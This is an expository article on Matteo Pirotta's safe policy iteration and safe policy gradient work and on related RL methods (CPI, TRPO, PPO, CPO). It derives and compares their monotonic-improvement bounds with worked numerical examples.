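# Matteo Pirotta's monotonic-improvement work and the history of safe policy optimization

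## Monotonic improvement and conservative policy iteration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Most of its algorithms repeatedly gather data with the current policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and use the data to build a new policy. This process doesn't guarantee that the new policy is better than the old one. An algorithm improves monotonically if each new policy provably earns at least as much reward, on average, as the one before it.

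Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) gave such a proof for an algorithm that works from estimates. Matteo Pirotta and his co-authors sharpened it from 2013 onwards in a family of methods they named safe policy iteration. "Safe" here means only that the average reward does not fall from one policy to the next. A policy that meets this condition can still do harm that the reward does not measure, and a single run can go badly even when the average rises.

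### Returns, advantages and visited states

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The return of a policy π is its expected sum of rewards, with later rewards shrunk by powers of a discount factor γ below 1:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

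*Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), uses rewards between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. The quantity 1/(1−γ) also acts as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps whose rewards contribute substantially to the return.

Write V(s) for the return from state s under π, and Q(s,a) for the return when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference:

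A_π(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Averaged over π's own action probabilities, the advantage is zero in every state. The last definition is the discounted state distribution, which records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits weighted less:

d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

### Why exact policy iteration improves, and estimates break it

Classical policy iteration alternates between computing Q for the current policy and switching to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q in every state. The greedy policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting state. Taking the greedy action once and then reverting to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same holds at the next state, so taking the greedy action twice is at least as good as taking it once. Repeating the argument for every later step gives the greedy policy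 itself.

The argument requires the true Q. In large problems the agent has only an estimate, usually from function approximation, which replaces the full table of values with a limited model such as a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network. If the estimated values are wrong by at most ε in any state, the greedy policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9.

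*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a four-state example of what can go wrong. The states, numbered 0 to 3, are arranged in a row. The actions L and R move the agent left or right with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. The two middle states give a reward of 1 and the end states give none, so the best policy is RRLL, which moves the agent toward the middle from both sides. The value estimate must be a parabola, which has only three coefficients to fit four values.

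The algorithm starts with RRRR, which spends about 89 percent of its time in state 3 and about 0.1 percent in state 0. A least-squares fit weighted by those frequencies is accurate on the right but poor on the left, and it gives state 0 a higher value than state 1. The greedy policy for this estimate is LLLL. By symmetry, the greedy policy for LLLL is RRRR, so the algorithm alternates between the two forever. Each spends about 11 percent of its time in the rewarded states, while RRLL would spend 90 percent there. When Koller and Parr weighted all four states equally, the algorithm went from RRRR to RLLL and then to the optimum. The parabola was therefore flexible enough, and the algorithm failed because the fit was weighted by how often the old policy visited each state.

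Researchers disputed how much harm such oscillation does outside small examples. *TD Pathologies* suggested that it might explain the poor scores of several methods on Tetris, then a common benchmark. Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* reported experiments that count against this explanation. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation* (2020) showed that the process can also fail without oscillating, by converging reliably to an arbitrarily bad policy even when the model can represent the optimal one.

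*Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work that attributes the oscillation to abrupt greedy updates, in which a tiny change in an estimate can change the chosen action. The natural remedy is to move only part of the way toward the greedy policy, which requires deciding how far to move.

### The performance-difference lemma

Kakade and Langford's answer rests on an exact formula for the gap between any two policies:

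J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d_π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s,a)

The new policy's performance minus the old policy's equals the old policy's average advantage over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, multiplied by the effective horizon. The proof adds and subtracts the old policy's value at each step of the new policy's path, then regroups the terms into advantages.

The formula is exact but awkward to use, because the weights d_π′ belong to a policy that has not run yet and the data come from the old one. Metelli and colleagues note that estimating the weights again for each candidate policy would be very demanding. The mismatch can be large. In the four-state chain, LLLL spends 89 percent of its time in state 0, where running RRRR had produced almost no data.

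### Conservative policy iteration

Conservative policy iteration (CPI) keeps the mismatch small by keeping the new policy close to the old one. It picks a target policy π̄, usually the greedy one, and mixes in a share α of it:

π_new(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s)

In each state the new policy follows the target with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues present the derivation of the best α in four steps.

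1. The old policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero, so the new policy's average advantage in any state is exactly α times the target's.
2. Suppose for a moment that the visited states did not change. The lemma would then give a gain of αA/(1−γ), where A is the expected advantage of the target policy, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The agent can estimate A from data it already has.
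3. The visited states do change, but only a little. In each state the action probabilities shift by at most 2α in total. After h steps the state probabilities have shifted by at most 2αh, and discounting turns this into a total shift of at most 2αγ/(1−γ).
4. No advantage exceeds 1/(1−γ) in size. The error from using the old states is therefore at most α/(1−γ) · 1/(1−γ) · 2αγ/(1−γ).

Subtracting the error from the gain yields the improvement bound:

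J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ αA/(1−γ) − 2γα²/(1−γ)³

The gain is linear in α and the penalty quadratic, so whenever A is positive a small enough step is certain to help. The right-hand side is largest at

α = (1−γ)²A/(4γ), where the guaranteed gain is (1−γ)A²/(8γ).

These results take a different form in the 2002 paper because Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ and replace a factor of γ in the penalty with 1.

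With γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the gain term is α and the penalty is 1,800α². The bound is largest at α = 1/3,600, or about 0.00028, where the new policy follows the target in one decision out of 3,600. The guaranteed gain is then about 0.00014, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. Above α = 0.00056, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. If the visited states stayed the same, a full switch to the target would gain 1.0, about 7,200 times the guaranteed amount.

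The step is tiny because the penalty contains three factors of 1/(1−γ), which multiply to a million at γ = 0.99. Each factor reflects a worst case, and these worst cases need not occur together. Kakade and Langford's theorem is slightly sharper than the simplified formula because it uses the target policy's largest average advantage in any single state instead of the theoretical maximum. They state that a two-state problem attains this version exactly, but they don't print the example. A general improvement therefore has to use more information about the two policies, as Pirotta and his co-authors later did to obtain a tighter bound.

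### What holds when the algorithm stops

In practice CPI must estimate A and needs a stopping rule. Kakade and Langford assume a subroutine that finds a target policy whose expected advantage is within ε of the best available. The algorithm estimates that advantage to within ε/3 by running the current policy many times. It stops if the estimate is below 2ε/3, and otherwise updates with a slightly reduced α. Kakade and Langford prove that, with probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, every update improves the return and the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the subroutine, where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1 and ε = 0.05 that is 28,800 calls. When the algorithm stops, no policy has an expected advantage of 2ε or more over the final one.

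That last property is local. It concerns the states that the final policy visits, and a much better policy might go elsewhere. To rule this out, Kakade and Langford assume that the agent can restart from states drawn from a distribution μ of the designer's choosing. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, places this assumption between two others: a full simulator that can start from any requested state, and a single unbroken run of experience with no restarts. Given such restarts, the final policy's shortfall from the optimum, in their scaled units, is at most

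2ε/(1−γ)² · maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s),

where d* is the discounted state distribution of an optimal policy. The ratio is finite only if μ covers every state that the optimal policy visits. A uniform μ over N states keeps it at N or below, which is little comfort when N is astronomically large. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where good policies go.

CPI raises the return measured from the restart distribution μ at every update, but the return from the problem's real starting states may fall. Kakade and Langford conclude that an update cannot always raise both.

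Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable Critics* that CPI's guarantee requires accurate values for every state-action pair, which function approximation cannot supply. This overstates the 2002 theorem's requirement, which is an estimate of one average, A, to within ε/3. The agent can get that estimate from fresh runs without relying on a fitted model. The objection does hold for implementations that take the advantages from a fitted model, as most modern ones do.

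As a remedy, Eshwar and colleagues propose changing how the model is fitted so that its estimates provably never exceed the true values and never decrease from one round to the next. The policy's actual return can still drop, but not below the current estimate. A revised version, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, adds a CPI-style mixture step with a guarantee for each update. The guarantee compares the new policy's return with the certified underestimate of the old policy's return, which is weaker than comparing the two returns.

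### The price in iterations and data

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares CPI with ordinary approximate policy iteration, which, unlike CPI, switches fully to the estimated greedy policy at each iteration. It also covers PSDP (policy search by dynamic programming), which stores its successive policies and runs them in sequence, newest first. The table gives the paper's bounds without constants. Here ε is the error of each greedy step, C* measures how well the training states cover those the optimal policy visits, and C_all measures how well they cover those visited under every possible sequence of policies.

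| Algorithm | Loss of the final policy | Iterations | Policies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | C_all · ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one |
| CPI | C* · ε/(1−γ)² | γ/ε² | one per iteration |
| PSDP | C* · ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one per iteration |

C_all can be infinite where C* is modest, so CPI's guarantee on the final policy can be arbitrarily better. But CPI is much slower, and at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 the formulas give about 9,000 iterations for CPI and 46 for the ordinary method. PSDP has nearly the same guarantee as CPI and is as fast as the ordinary method, which suggests that a good final policy does not require tiny steps. Scherrer judged CPI's prescribed step size too cautious for practical use and recommended a line search or a small fixed α.

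CPI also needs many samples. It runs for about 1/ε² rounds, and each round needs about 1/ε² samples to estimate the advantages, for a total of about ε⁻⁴. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, cut this to ε⁻³ by carrying samples over from one round to the next. Successive policies differ so little that old estimates remain useful after a small correction. For ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100. The ε⁻³ result is for reaching a local optimum, a policy that no small step towards another policy in the class can improve by more than a margin set by ε.

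For global near-optimality, they improved the known rate from ε⁻³ to ε⁻². That result assumes that every mixture of the available policies visits the states an optimal policy would visit, and it leaves a residual error if the class cannot express good enough greedy policies. Both theorems concern the policy the algorithm returns at the end, and neither guarantees that each update improves the policy.

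## Pirotta's tighter bounds: safe policy iteration and safe policy gradients

Matteo Pirotta and his co-authors kept CPI's guarantee for every update and looked for bounds that allow larger steps. Pirotta took his doctorate at Politecnico di Milano under Luca Bascetta and Marcello Restelli, spent almost two years as a postdoc at Inria Lille, and joined Facebook AI Research in Paris, now Meta's FAIR, in October 2018. His web page, which has a CV from October 2022, lists him there as a research scientist. His more recent work is on behavioural foundation models, which learn many movements in advance and then perform new tasks on request. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, for example, he, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained Meta Motivo, which controls a virtual humanoid.

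Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, explain what "safe" means in this line of work. They assume that the reward reflects all harm, whether lost money or a damaged machine, and they require that no update lowers the return. If the first policy is safe, every later one is too, but later policies may do as much harm as the first. The requirement applies throughout learning because a robot that learns on real hardware has to run the intermediate policies as well as the final one.

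### Measuring the penalty instead of assuming the worst

CPI's penalty assumes that the target policy shares no actions with the current one and that advantages are as large as the rewards allow. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, replaced both assumptions with quantities computed from the two policies. In the sharper form that Metelli and colleagues published in 2021, the quantities are:

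- D, the distance between the target and the current policy. In each state, add up the absolute differences between their action probabilities, then average over the states that the current policy visits. D runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no action in common.
- S, the spread of the target's advantage. Compute the target's average advantage in each state, then subtract the lowest value from the highest. S is at most 2/(1−γ).

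The safe policy iteration (SPI) bound for a mixture with coefficient α is then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ αA/(1−γ) − γα²DS/(2(1−γ)²)

The gain term is the same as CPI's. The penalty again bounds the error from using the old policy's states, but its derivation differs in two ways. First, the state distribution shifts by at most γαD/(1−γ) in total, whereas CPI's bound used 2 instead of D. Second, the old and new state distributions both sum to 1, so adding the same constant to the advantage in every state doesn't change the error. The error per unit of shift is therefore at most αS/2, half the spread of the mixture's advantage across states. If the target had the same advantage in every state, S would be zero and a full switch would be safe.

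The bound is largest at

α = (1−γ)A/(γDS), where the guaranteed gain is A²/(2γDS).

If the formula gives an α above 1, the algorithm switches fully to the target.

If D = 0.5 and S = 0.4 in the earlier case of γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the measured product DS is 0.2, whereas CPI in effect uses the maximum, 2 × 20 = 40. The step and the guaranteed gain are therefore both 200 times larger under SPI. α rises from 0.00028 to about 0.056, so the new policy follows the target in one decision out of 18 instead of one in 3,600. The guaranteed gain rises from 0.00014 to about 0.028. When D and S take their largest values, the SPI bound reduces to CPI's simplified bound, so SPI never guarantees a smaller gain than CPI.

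The new penalty also changes which target is best. For CPI, the best target is always the greedy policy, which maximizes A. Under the SPI bound, a target with A = 0.09 and D = 0.25 would guarantee a gain of 0.045 at the same spread, compared with 0.028 for the greedy target in the example. Metelli and colleagues suggest comparing the greedy policy with the previous target and keeping whichever guarantees the larger gain.

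### What the 2013 paper proved and what 2021 added

The 2013 bound already used the spread S, but it took the largest distance in any single state instead of the average. A target that reverses the current policy in one rarely visited state and agrees with it elsewhere has a distance of 2 by the old measure and almost 0 by the new one. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that Achiam and colleagues derived a similar averaged bound in 2017 for constrained policy optimization.

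In 2013, Pirotta and his co-authors also proved how many updates the algorithm takes to stop. If it stops once A falls to κ/(1−γ), where the user chooses the threshold κ, both CPI and SPI need on the order of 1/κ² updates. If the target policy stays fixed, SPI needs only on the order of 1/κ. For κ = 0.01, that means 100 updates instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The speed-up comes from SPI's step size α growing as the current policy approaches a fixed target. A, D and S all shrink together during this approach. Halving all three halves the numerator of α and quarters the denominator, so α doubles. Eventually α reaches 1 and the policy reaches the target. CPI's α is proportional to A alone, so its steps get smaller as the policy improves and it never quite reaches the target.

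Metelli and colleagues used this to prove that SPI reaches the optimal policy in finitely many updates without a stopping threshold. They assume that every policy visits every state with positive frequency, which holds if the agent can start in any state, and that only one policy is optimal. If there were several optimal policies, the algorithm might keep switching between them as targets, and its distance to the current target might never shrink to zero. A version of the theorem allows small estimation errors, but how small they must be depends on properties of the problem that the user doesn't know.

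The remaining additions let an update adjust the policy more finely. The 2013 paper had a second algorithm with a separate coefficient for each state. It sets the coefficient to zero where the target policy has no positive advantage. In the other states, it moves the policy towards the target as far as a shared limit on the change in action probabilities allows. The 2021 paper added a third algorithm with a coefficient for each state and action. Within a state, it can move probability from the actions with the lowest estimated value to those with the highest without changing the ones in between, even if the target would change them.

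The extra freedom has a cost. The averaged distance links the coefficients of different states in a way that has no simple solution, so both finer-grained algorithms use a looser penalty,

γU²Q_max/(2(1−γ)²),

where U is the largest change in action probabilities in any state and Q_max is the largest action value. More coefficients therefore don't always mean a larger guaranteed gain.

### The 50-state chain with exact values

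Metelli and colleagues tested this trade-off on a chain similar to the four-state one, but with 50 states and the same two actions. The agent earned a reward of 1 for entering either of two states, one a quarter of the way in from each end. The discount factor was 0.9. All the algorithms used the true values and started from a policy that chose between the actions at random.

| Algorithm | Penalty based on | Updates to the optimal policy |
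|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | no penalty, full switch | 1 |
| SPI, one coefficient | average distance and spread | 44 |
| SPI, per state or per state and action | largest change and largest value | over 100 |
| SPI, one coefficient | largest change and largest value | almost 300 |
| CPI | theoretical worst cases | only in the limit |

The two single-coefficient rows use the same kind of update and differ only in the bound, and the sharper penalty cut the number of updates from almost 300 to 44. The two algorithms with the looser penalty differ only in whether they use separate coefficients, which also helped, though less. The per-state and per-state-action versions behaved identically because the chain has only two actions, so any probability taken from one must go to the other.

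These counts come from a single run, but Metelli and colleagues repeated the comparison on chains of 10, 20 and 50 states with three discount factors, using 10 random starting policies for each. CPI was slower than the SPI algorithms every time. Their general convergence theorem does little to explain the observed speed, because its bound shrinks only as 1/N after N updates. For the 50-state chain, with the visit frequencies that a uniform start guarantees, the bound ensures a return within 0.1 of the optimum only after about 18 billion updates.

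### Why caution needs estimated values to be worthwhile

Policy iteration performed much better because it used the true values. With true values, switching fully to the greedy policy can't lower the return, and taking a smaller step only delays the improvement.

With estimated values, the target policy may be worse than the current policy in some states, as in the four-state chain. A small step toward the target limits how much more often the agent visits those states.

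Estimation also takes back part of what SPI gained. The spread S depends on the highest and lowest advantages over all states, and accurate estimates of such extremes need many samples. For sampled data, Metelli and colleagues therefore return to the theoretical maximum for the values. They also subtract the largest possible estimation error e from the estimated advantage Â:

α = (1−γ)²(Â − e)/(γD_max²)

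D_max is the largest distance in any single state. If the current policy picks between two actions at random and the target always picks one of them, D_max is 1 and the step is four times CPI's for the same advantage. If the target completely reverses the policy in even one state, D_max is 2 and the step is exactly CPI's. The factor of 200 in the worked example therefore applies when the values are known, and the improvement may be much smaller with sampled data.

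The estimate itself requires a lot of simulation. In the running example, by Metelli and colleagues' formula, one update towards a given target takes about 213,000 simulated runs of 74 steps each to measure an advantage of 0.1 to within 0.05 with 90 percent confidence.

### From mixtures to policy gradients

Pirotta and Pecorino (2012), in a Milan thesis on the same algorithms, point out another limit: computing the greedy policy requires a list of all the states. That excludes most robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Policy gradient methods avoid the list. They describe the policy by a formula with adjustable parameters θ, estimate the gradient ∇J(θ), which is the direction in which the return rises fastest, and move the parameters that way:

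θ_new = θ + η∇J(θ)

The step size η now plays the part of the mixing coefficient, and too large a value can again lower the return.

Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta derived a safe choice of η for Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a bell curve whose centre depends on the state, in *Adaptive Step-Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (2013). They also used Pinsker's inequality to replace the distance between policies with the KL divergence, as trust-region methods later did. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli then made the amount of data adjustable too, again for Gaussian policies, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017).

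The 2019 paper extended the guarantee to a much wider class called smoothing policies, which includes Gaussian policies and the softmax policies common in problems with a fixed list of actions. A policy is smoothing if three averages over its own actions stay below fixed limits in every state and for all parameters. The averages are taken over the length of the gradient of the log action probability with respect to the policy parameters (limit ψ), the square of that length (limit κ), and the size of the corresponding matrix of second derivatives (limit ξ).

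### The step 1/L

These limits control how sharply the return can curve as the parameters change. With rewards of size at most R, Papini and colleagues bound the curvature by

L = R/(1−γ)² · (2γψ²/(1−γ) + κ + ξ)

The terms with κ and ξ come from changing how the agent acts in a state while the values of the actions stay fixed. Those values are at most R/(1−γ), and summing over the horizon adds another factor of 1/(1−γ). The term with ψ² arises because the same parameter change also alters the agent's later behaviour, which changes the values of the actions. This interaction adds a third factor of 1/(1−γ).

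A function with curvature at most L can't fall below its straight-line prediction by more than L/2 times the squared length of the move. For a step along the gradient this gives

J(θ_new) − J(θ) ≥ η‖∇J‖² − (L/2)η²‖∇J‖²

The gain term is linear in the step size η and the penalty term is quadratic, as in CPI. The right-hand side is largest at η = 1/L, where the guaranteed improvement is ‖∇J‖²/(2L), and it falls to zero at η = 2/L.

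For example, a Gaussian policy might have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is a weighted sum of state features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and rewards between −1 and 1. Then ψ² = 2/π, because the average absolute value of standard normal noise is √(2/π), and κ = ξ = 1. At γ = 0.9, L is about 1,346, the step is about 0.0007, and the guaranteed gain with a gradient of length 1 is about 0.0004. At γ = 0.99, L is about 1.28 million and the step is below 0.000001.

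The step also shrinks as the policy becomes less random. Halving the standard deviation quadruples L and so quarters the step, which makes the guarantee most restrictive for nearly deterministic policies.

SPI is faster because it measures how far apart two particular policies are. The policy-gradient result loses this advantage because L covers the sharpest curvature that any policy in the class could produce. L also contains the same three horizon factors as CPI's penalty. But the result applies to continuous states and actions and needs no greedy policy.

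### Noisy gradients

So far the guarantee is certain, because it assumes the exact gradient. In practice the agent estimates the gradient from N trajectories, each a complete run of the current policy. Suppose that the estimate ĝ lies within e of the true gradient with probability at least 1−δ, where e shrinks as 1/√N. In the worst case the whole error points the wrong way, and the gain term drops from η‖ĝ‖² to η‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − e). The best step becomes

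η = (1/L)(1 − e/‖ĝ‖), where the guaranteed gain is (‖ĝ‖ − e)²/(2L).

Each update now improves the return with probability at least 1−δ. If the possible error is as large as the estimate, the bound permits no step.

A fixed batch size therefore works badly, because a small batch stops learning once the gradient becomes small and a large one wastes data early on. In the journal version, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022) choose the step size and batch size together to get the largest guaranteed gain per trajectory. They use a constant step size of 1/(2L) and collect enough trajectories to reduce the possible error in the gradient estimate to half the estimate's length. The guaranteed gain is then ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). When the gradient becomes ten times smaller, each update needs about 100 times as many trajectories and guarantees a hundredth of the gain.

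The right batch size depends on an estimate that the agent can compute only after collecting the batch. Safe Policy Gradient (SPG) therefore adds trajectories one at a time and stops when it has enough. It divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the points at which it might stop, so that checking repeatedly doesn't weaken the guarantee.

A guarantee for each update is weaker than one for the whole run. At δ = 0.05, a run of 1,000 updates could include 50 that lower the return. To be 95 percent sure that none does, the user can set δ to 0.00005 for each update. The 2019 version used the variance of the estimate and Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error, so this stricter setting requires 1,000 times as much data. The journal version proves a tighter bound for Gaussian and softmax policies. With that bound, the data required grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, and the stricter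 setting requires at most about 2.4 times as much.

Even so, Papini and colleagues report that SPG converges slowly, even on small problems. For their simulated control tasks, they used an improved curvature limit that Yuan and colleagues proved in 2021, which drops the ψ² term and therefore one horizon factor. In the Gaussian example, this limit raises 1/L to 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and to 0.00005 at γ = 0.99, about 7 and 64 times the earlier values. Papini and colleagues also note that SPG could double its step size to 1/L with the same batches. At that step size, the bound guarantees only that performance does not decrease.

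## What trust-region and constrained methods kept and dropped

Safe policy iteration and safe policy gradients take their step sizes from an improvement bound, which makes the steps safe but often tiny. Trust-region methods start from a similar bound but take larger steps than the bound guarantees are safe. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) established this approach in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. They proved monotonic improvement for an idealized algorithm, then approximated it to get TRPO, which could train neural networks.

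Most papers in this line of work state their bounds in total variation, which is half the L1 distance used in the previous section. The formulas below still use the L1 distance, but D (its average over visited states) and D_max (its largest value in any state) now measure the distance from the old policy to the new one rather than to the target.

### The bound behind TRPO

CPI's guarantee covers only mixtures of policies, and an agent that mixes neural networks has to store all of them. TRPO's theorem covers any new policy:

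J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ A/(1−γ) − γA_max D_max²/(1−γ)²

Here A is the new policy's expected advantage over the states the old policy visits. A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

In one of their two proofs, Schulman and colleagues run both policies on the same random numbers, matched so that the policies choose different actions with probability at most D_max/2 in any state. Both policies visit the same states until their actions first differ, and the gain term correctly counts the advantage of that first differing action. Errors arise only in runs where the policies differ at least twice, so the penalty grows with the square of D_max.

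The looser of the two SPI penalties has the same form as TRPO's, but with half the largest action value in place of A_max. TRPO's penalty is therefore smaller whenever A_max is less than half the largest action value.

Schulman and colleagues then switch to the KL divergence, the average over the old policy's actions of the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. With KL_max as its largest value in any state, the bound becomes

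J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ A/(1−γ) − C·KL_max, where C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)².

An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side of the bound at every update improves monotonically, because keeping the old policy makes that side zero, so its maximum can't be negative. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with language models, still starts from the total-variation form of this bound.

Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 distance to √(2·KL). Schulman and colleagues use a weaker inequality, which doubles their penalty. Metelli and colleagues give the limit as √(KL/2), which is correct for total variation but not for the L1 distance they apply it to. For example, if a policy moves from choosing two actions equally often to a 60–40 split, the L1 distance is 0.2. The correct limit is 0.202, but their formula gives 0.10, which is less than the actual distance.

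### From the theorem to the algorithm

TRPO departs from the idealized algorithm in four steps.

1. A constraint replaces the penalty. The coefficient C is so large that the steps would be tiny, and Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller one reliably. They therefore maximize A subject to KL_max ≤ δ, and they set δ to 0.01 in their experiments.
2. An average replaces the maximum. A limit on KL_max means a separate constraint for every state, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the visited states instead.
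3. Samples replace exact values. TRPO estimates the action values from simulated runs, with a million steps per update for the hopping and walking robots. The theorem ignores the error in these estimates, which Kakade and Langford's analysis of CPI had included.
4. A line search checks the step. TRPO finds a direction from a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the constraint. It tries the longest step that the approximate constraint allows, then shortens it until the estimated objective improves and the average KL divergence is within δ. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

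The guarantee is lost at step 1, even if the agent knows every advantage exactly. The experiments used γ = 0.99, and no state's average advantage can exceed D_max·A_max, so the gain term is at most 100·D_max·A_max. The penalty is 9,900·D_max²·A_max, which is larger than any possible gain once D_max passes about 0.01. A less simplified version of the bound, in the proof, raises this threshold to about 0.02, but a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.14.

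Step 2, which limits the average KL divergence across states instead of the maximum, widens the gap. Suppose the old policy spends 0.1 percent of its time in some state, where it takes one action 99 percent of the time. Reversing those odds gives a KL divergence of 4.5 in that state but adds only 0.0045 to the average, less than half the allowance. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum constraint only on a small pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average constraint.

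The line search can't close the gap because it checks the estimated objective and the KL divergence, not the return itself. Papini and colleagues conclude that TRPO, though very efficient, "cannot be considered safe". They call a method safe only if no update lowers the return, and by that definition the arithmetic above supports their conclusion. Schulman and colleagues had claimed only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

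### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also removes the constraint. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted a method with TRPO's reliability that needed only ordinary gradient steps. Let r be the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. TRPO's objective averages r times the estimated advantage Â. PPO averages

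min(r·Â, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·Â),

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearer end of it. The width of 0.2 is adjustable. If an action has a positive advantage, raising r above 1.2 brings no further reward in the objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering r below 0.8 brings none.

Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio outside the clipping range, but the ratio can still leave it. All actions share the network's parameters, so an update that favours one action can push another action's ratio past the limit.

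The introduction to the 2017 PPO paper describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the derivation later in the paper shows only that it is a lower bound on the unclipped objective. Neither objective accounts for the change in visited states. While every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the two objectives are equal and PPO subtracts no penalty, although the policy may have moved by a distance of 0.2. At γ = 0.99, that is about 20 times the distance at which TRPO's bound stops guaranteeing improvement.

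PPO therefore loses the guarantee when it replaces the penalty with clipping, even without sampling error. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, also notes that the objective is not generally a lower bound without a KL term. Papini and colleagues place PPO "even further from its safe-learning roots" than TRPO.

The 2017 paper also tested versions with a KL penalty, which are closer to the theorem. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the KL-penalty versions averaged at most 0.74 over seven simulated robot tasks. Clipping reached 0.82, and the objective with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39.

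### A bound on the average distance

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, partly repaired TRPO's second step by proving a bound that uses the average distance:

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ A/(1−γ) − γMD/(1−γ)²

M is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any single state.

The sharper SPI bound of 2021 has the same form but replaces M with S/2, half the spread of the advantage. S/2 is never larger than M and can be much smaller. If the new policy's average advantage ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 across states, M is 0.5 and S/2 is 0.1.

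The agent can estimate D from the states it visits, whereas D_max depends on states it may never have seen. But M is still a maximum over all states. For M, Achiam suggests either a worst-case value, which may make the steps too small, or a heuristic one, which may let the return fall. He also extends the bound to estimated advantages. If no estimate is off by more than c, the penalty grows by cD/(1−γ). This fills the gap TRPO's theorem left at step 3, if the user knows c.

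Applied to TRPO, the averaged bound limits how much one update can lose. The old policy always satisfies the constraint and has an expected advantage of zero, so the best policy within the constraint has an expected advantage of at least zero. Only the penalty remains:

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ)·γM/(1−γ)²

For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 140. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns range only from 0 to 100, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. Limiting the loss to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

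### Constrained policy optimization

Monotonic improvement concerns a single return. A designer may prefer to measure harm separately, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to every step a robot spends in a forbidden area. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) adds such a cost and requires its expected discounted sum, J_C, to stay at or below a limit d.

The averaged bound applies to costs as well as rewards; reversing the sign of the penalty gives an upper bound on cost. Achiam and colleagues first describe an update that subtracts the penalty from the expected gain and adds the corresponding margin to the predicted cost. If the first policy meets the cost limit, this update never lowers the return or breaks the limit. They expected its steps to be too small in practice when γ is close to 1.

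Their practical method, CPO, drops both margins and uses a trust region instead. It maximizes A subject to two conditions: the average KL divergence is at most δ, and the predicted cost satisfies

J_C(π) + A_C/(1−γ) ≤ d,

where A_C is the new policy's expected advantage in cost. The prediction uses the old policy's states, so the true cost can exceed the limit. In the worst case,

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γM_C/(1−γ)²,

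where M_C is the counterpart of M for costs. For δ = 0.01 and M_C = 0.1, the possible excess is about 1.3 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 140, more than the largest total cost that a charge of at most 1 per step can produce.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) accurately claims "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in its abstract, but later says that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The stronger claim holds for the cautious update but not for CPO.

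CPO's implementation uses TRPO's approximations, so even the worst-case limit no longer strictly applies. Achiam and colleagues provide two remedies. First, if no step within the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, the algorithm makes an update that only reduces the cost. Such an update may lower the return, so enforcing a cost limit can conflict with monotonic improvement. Second, they add a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin.

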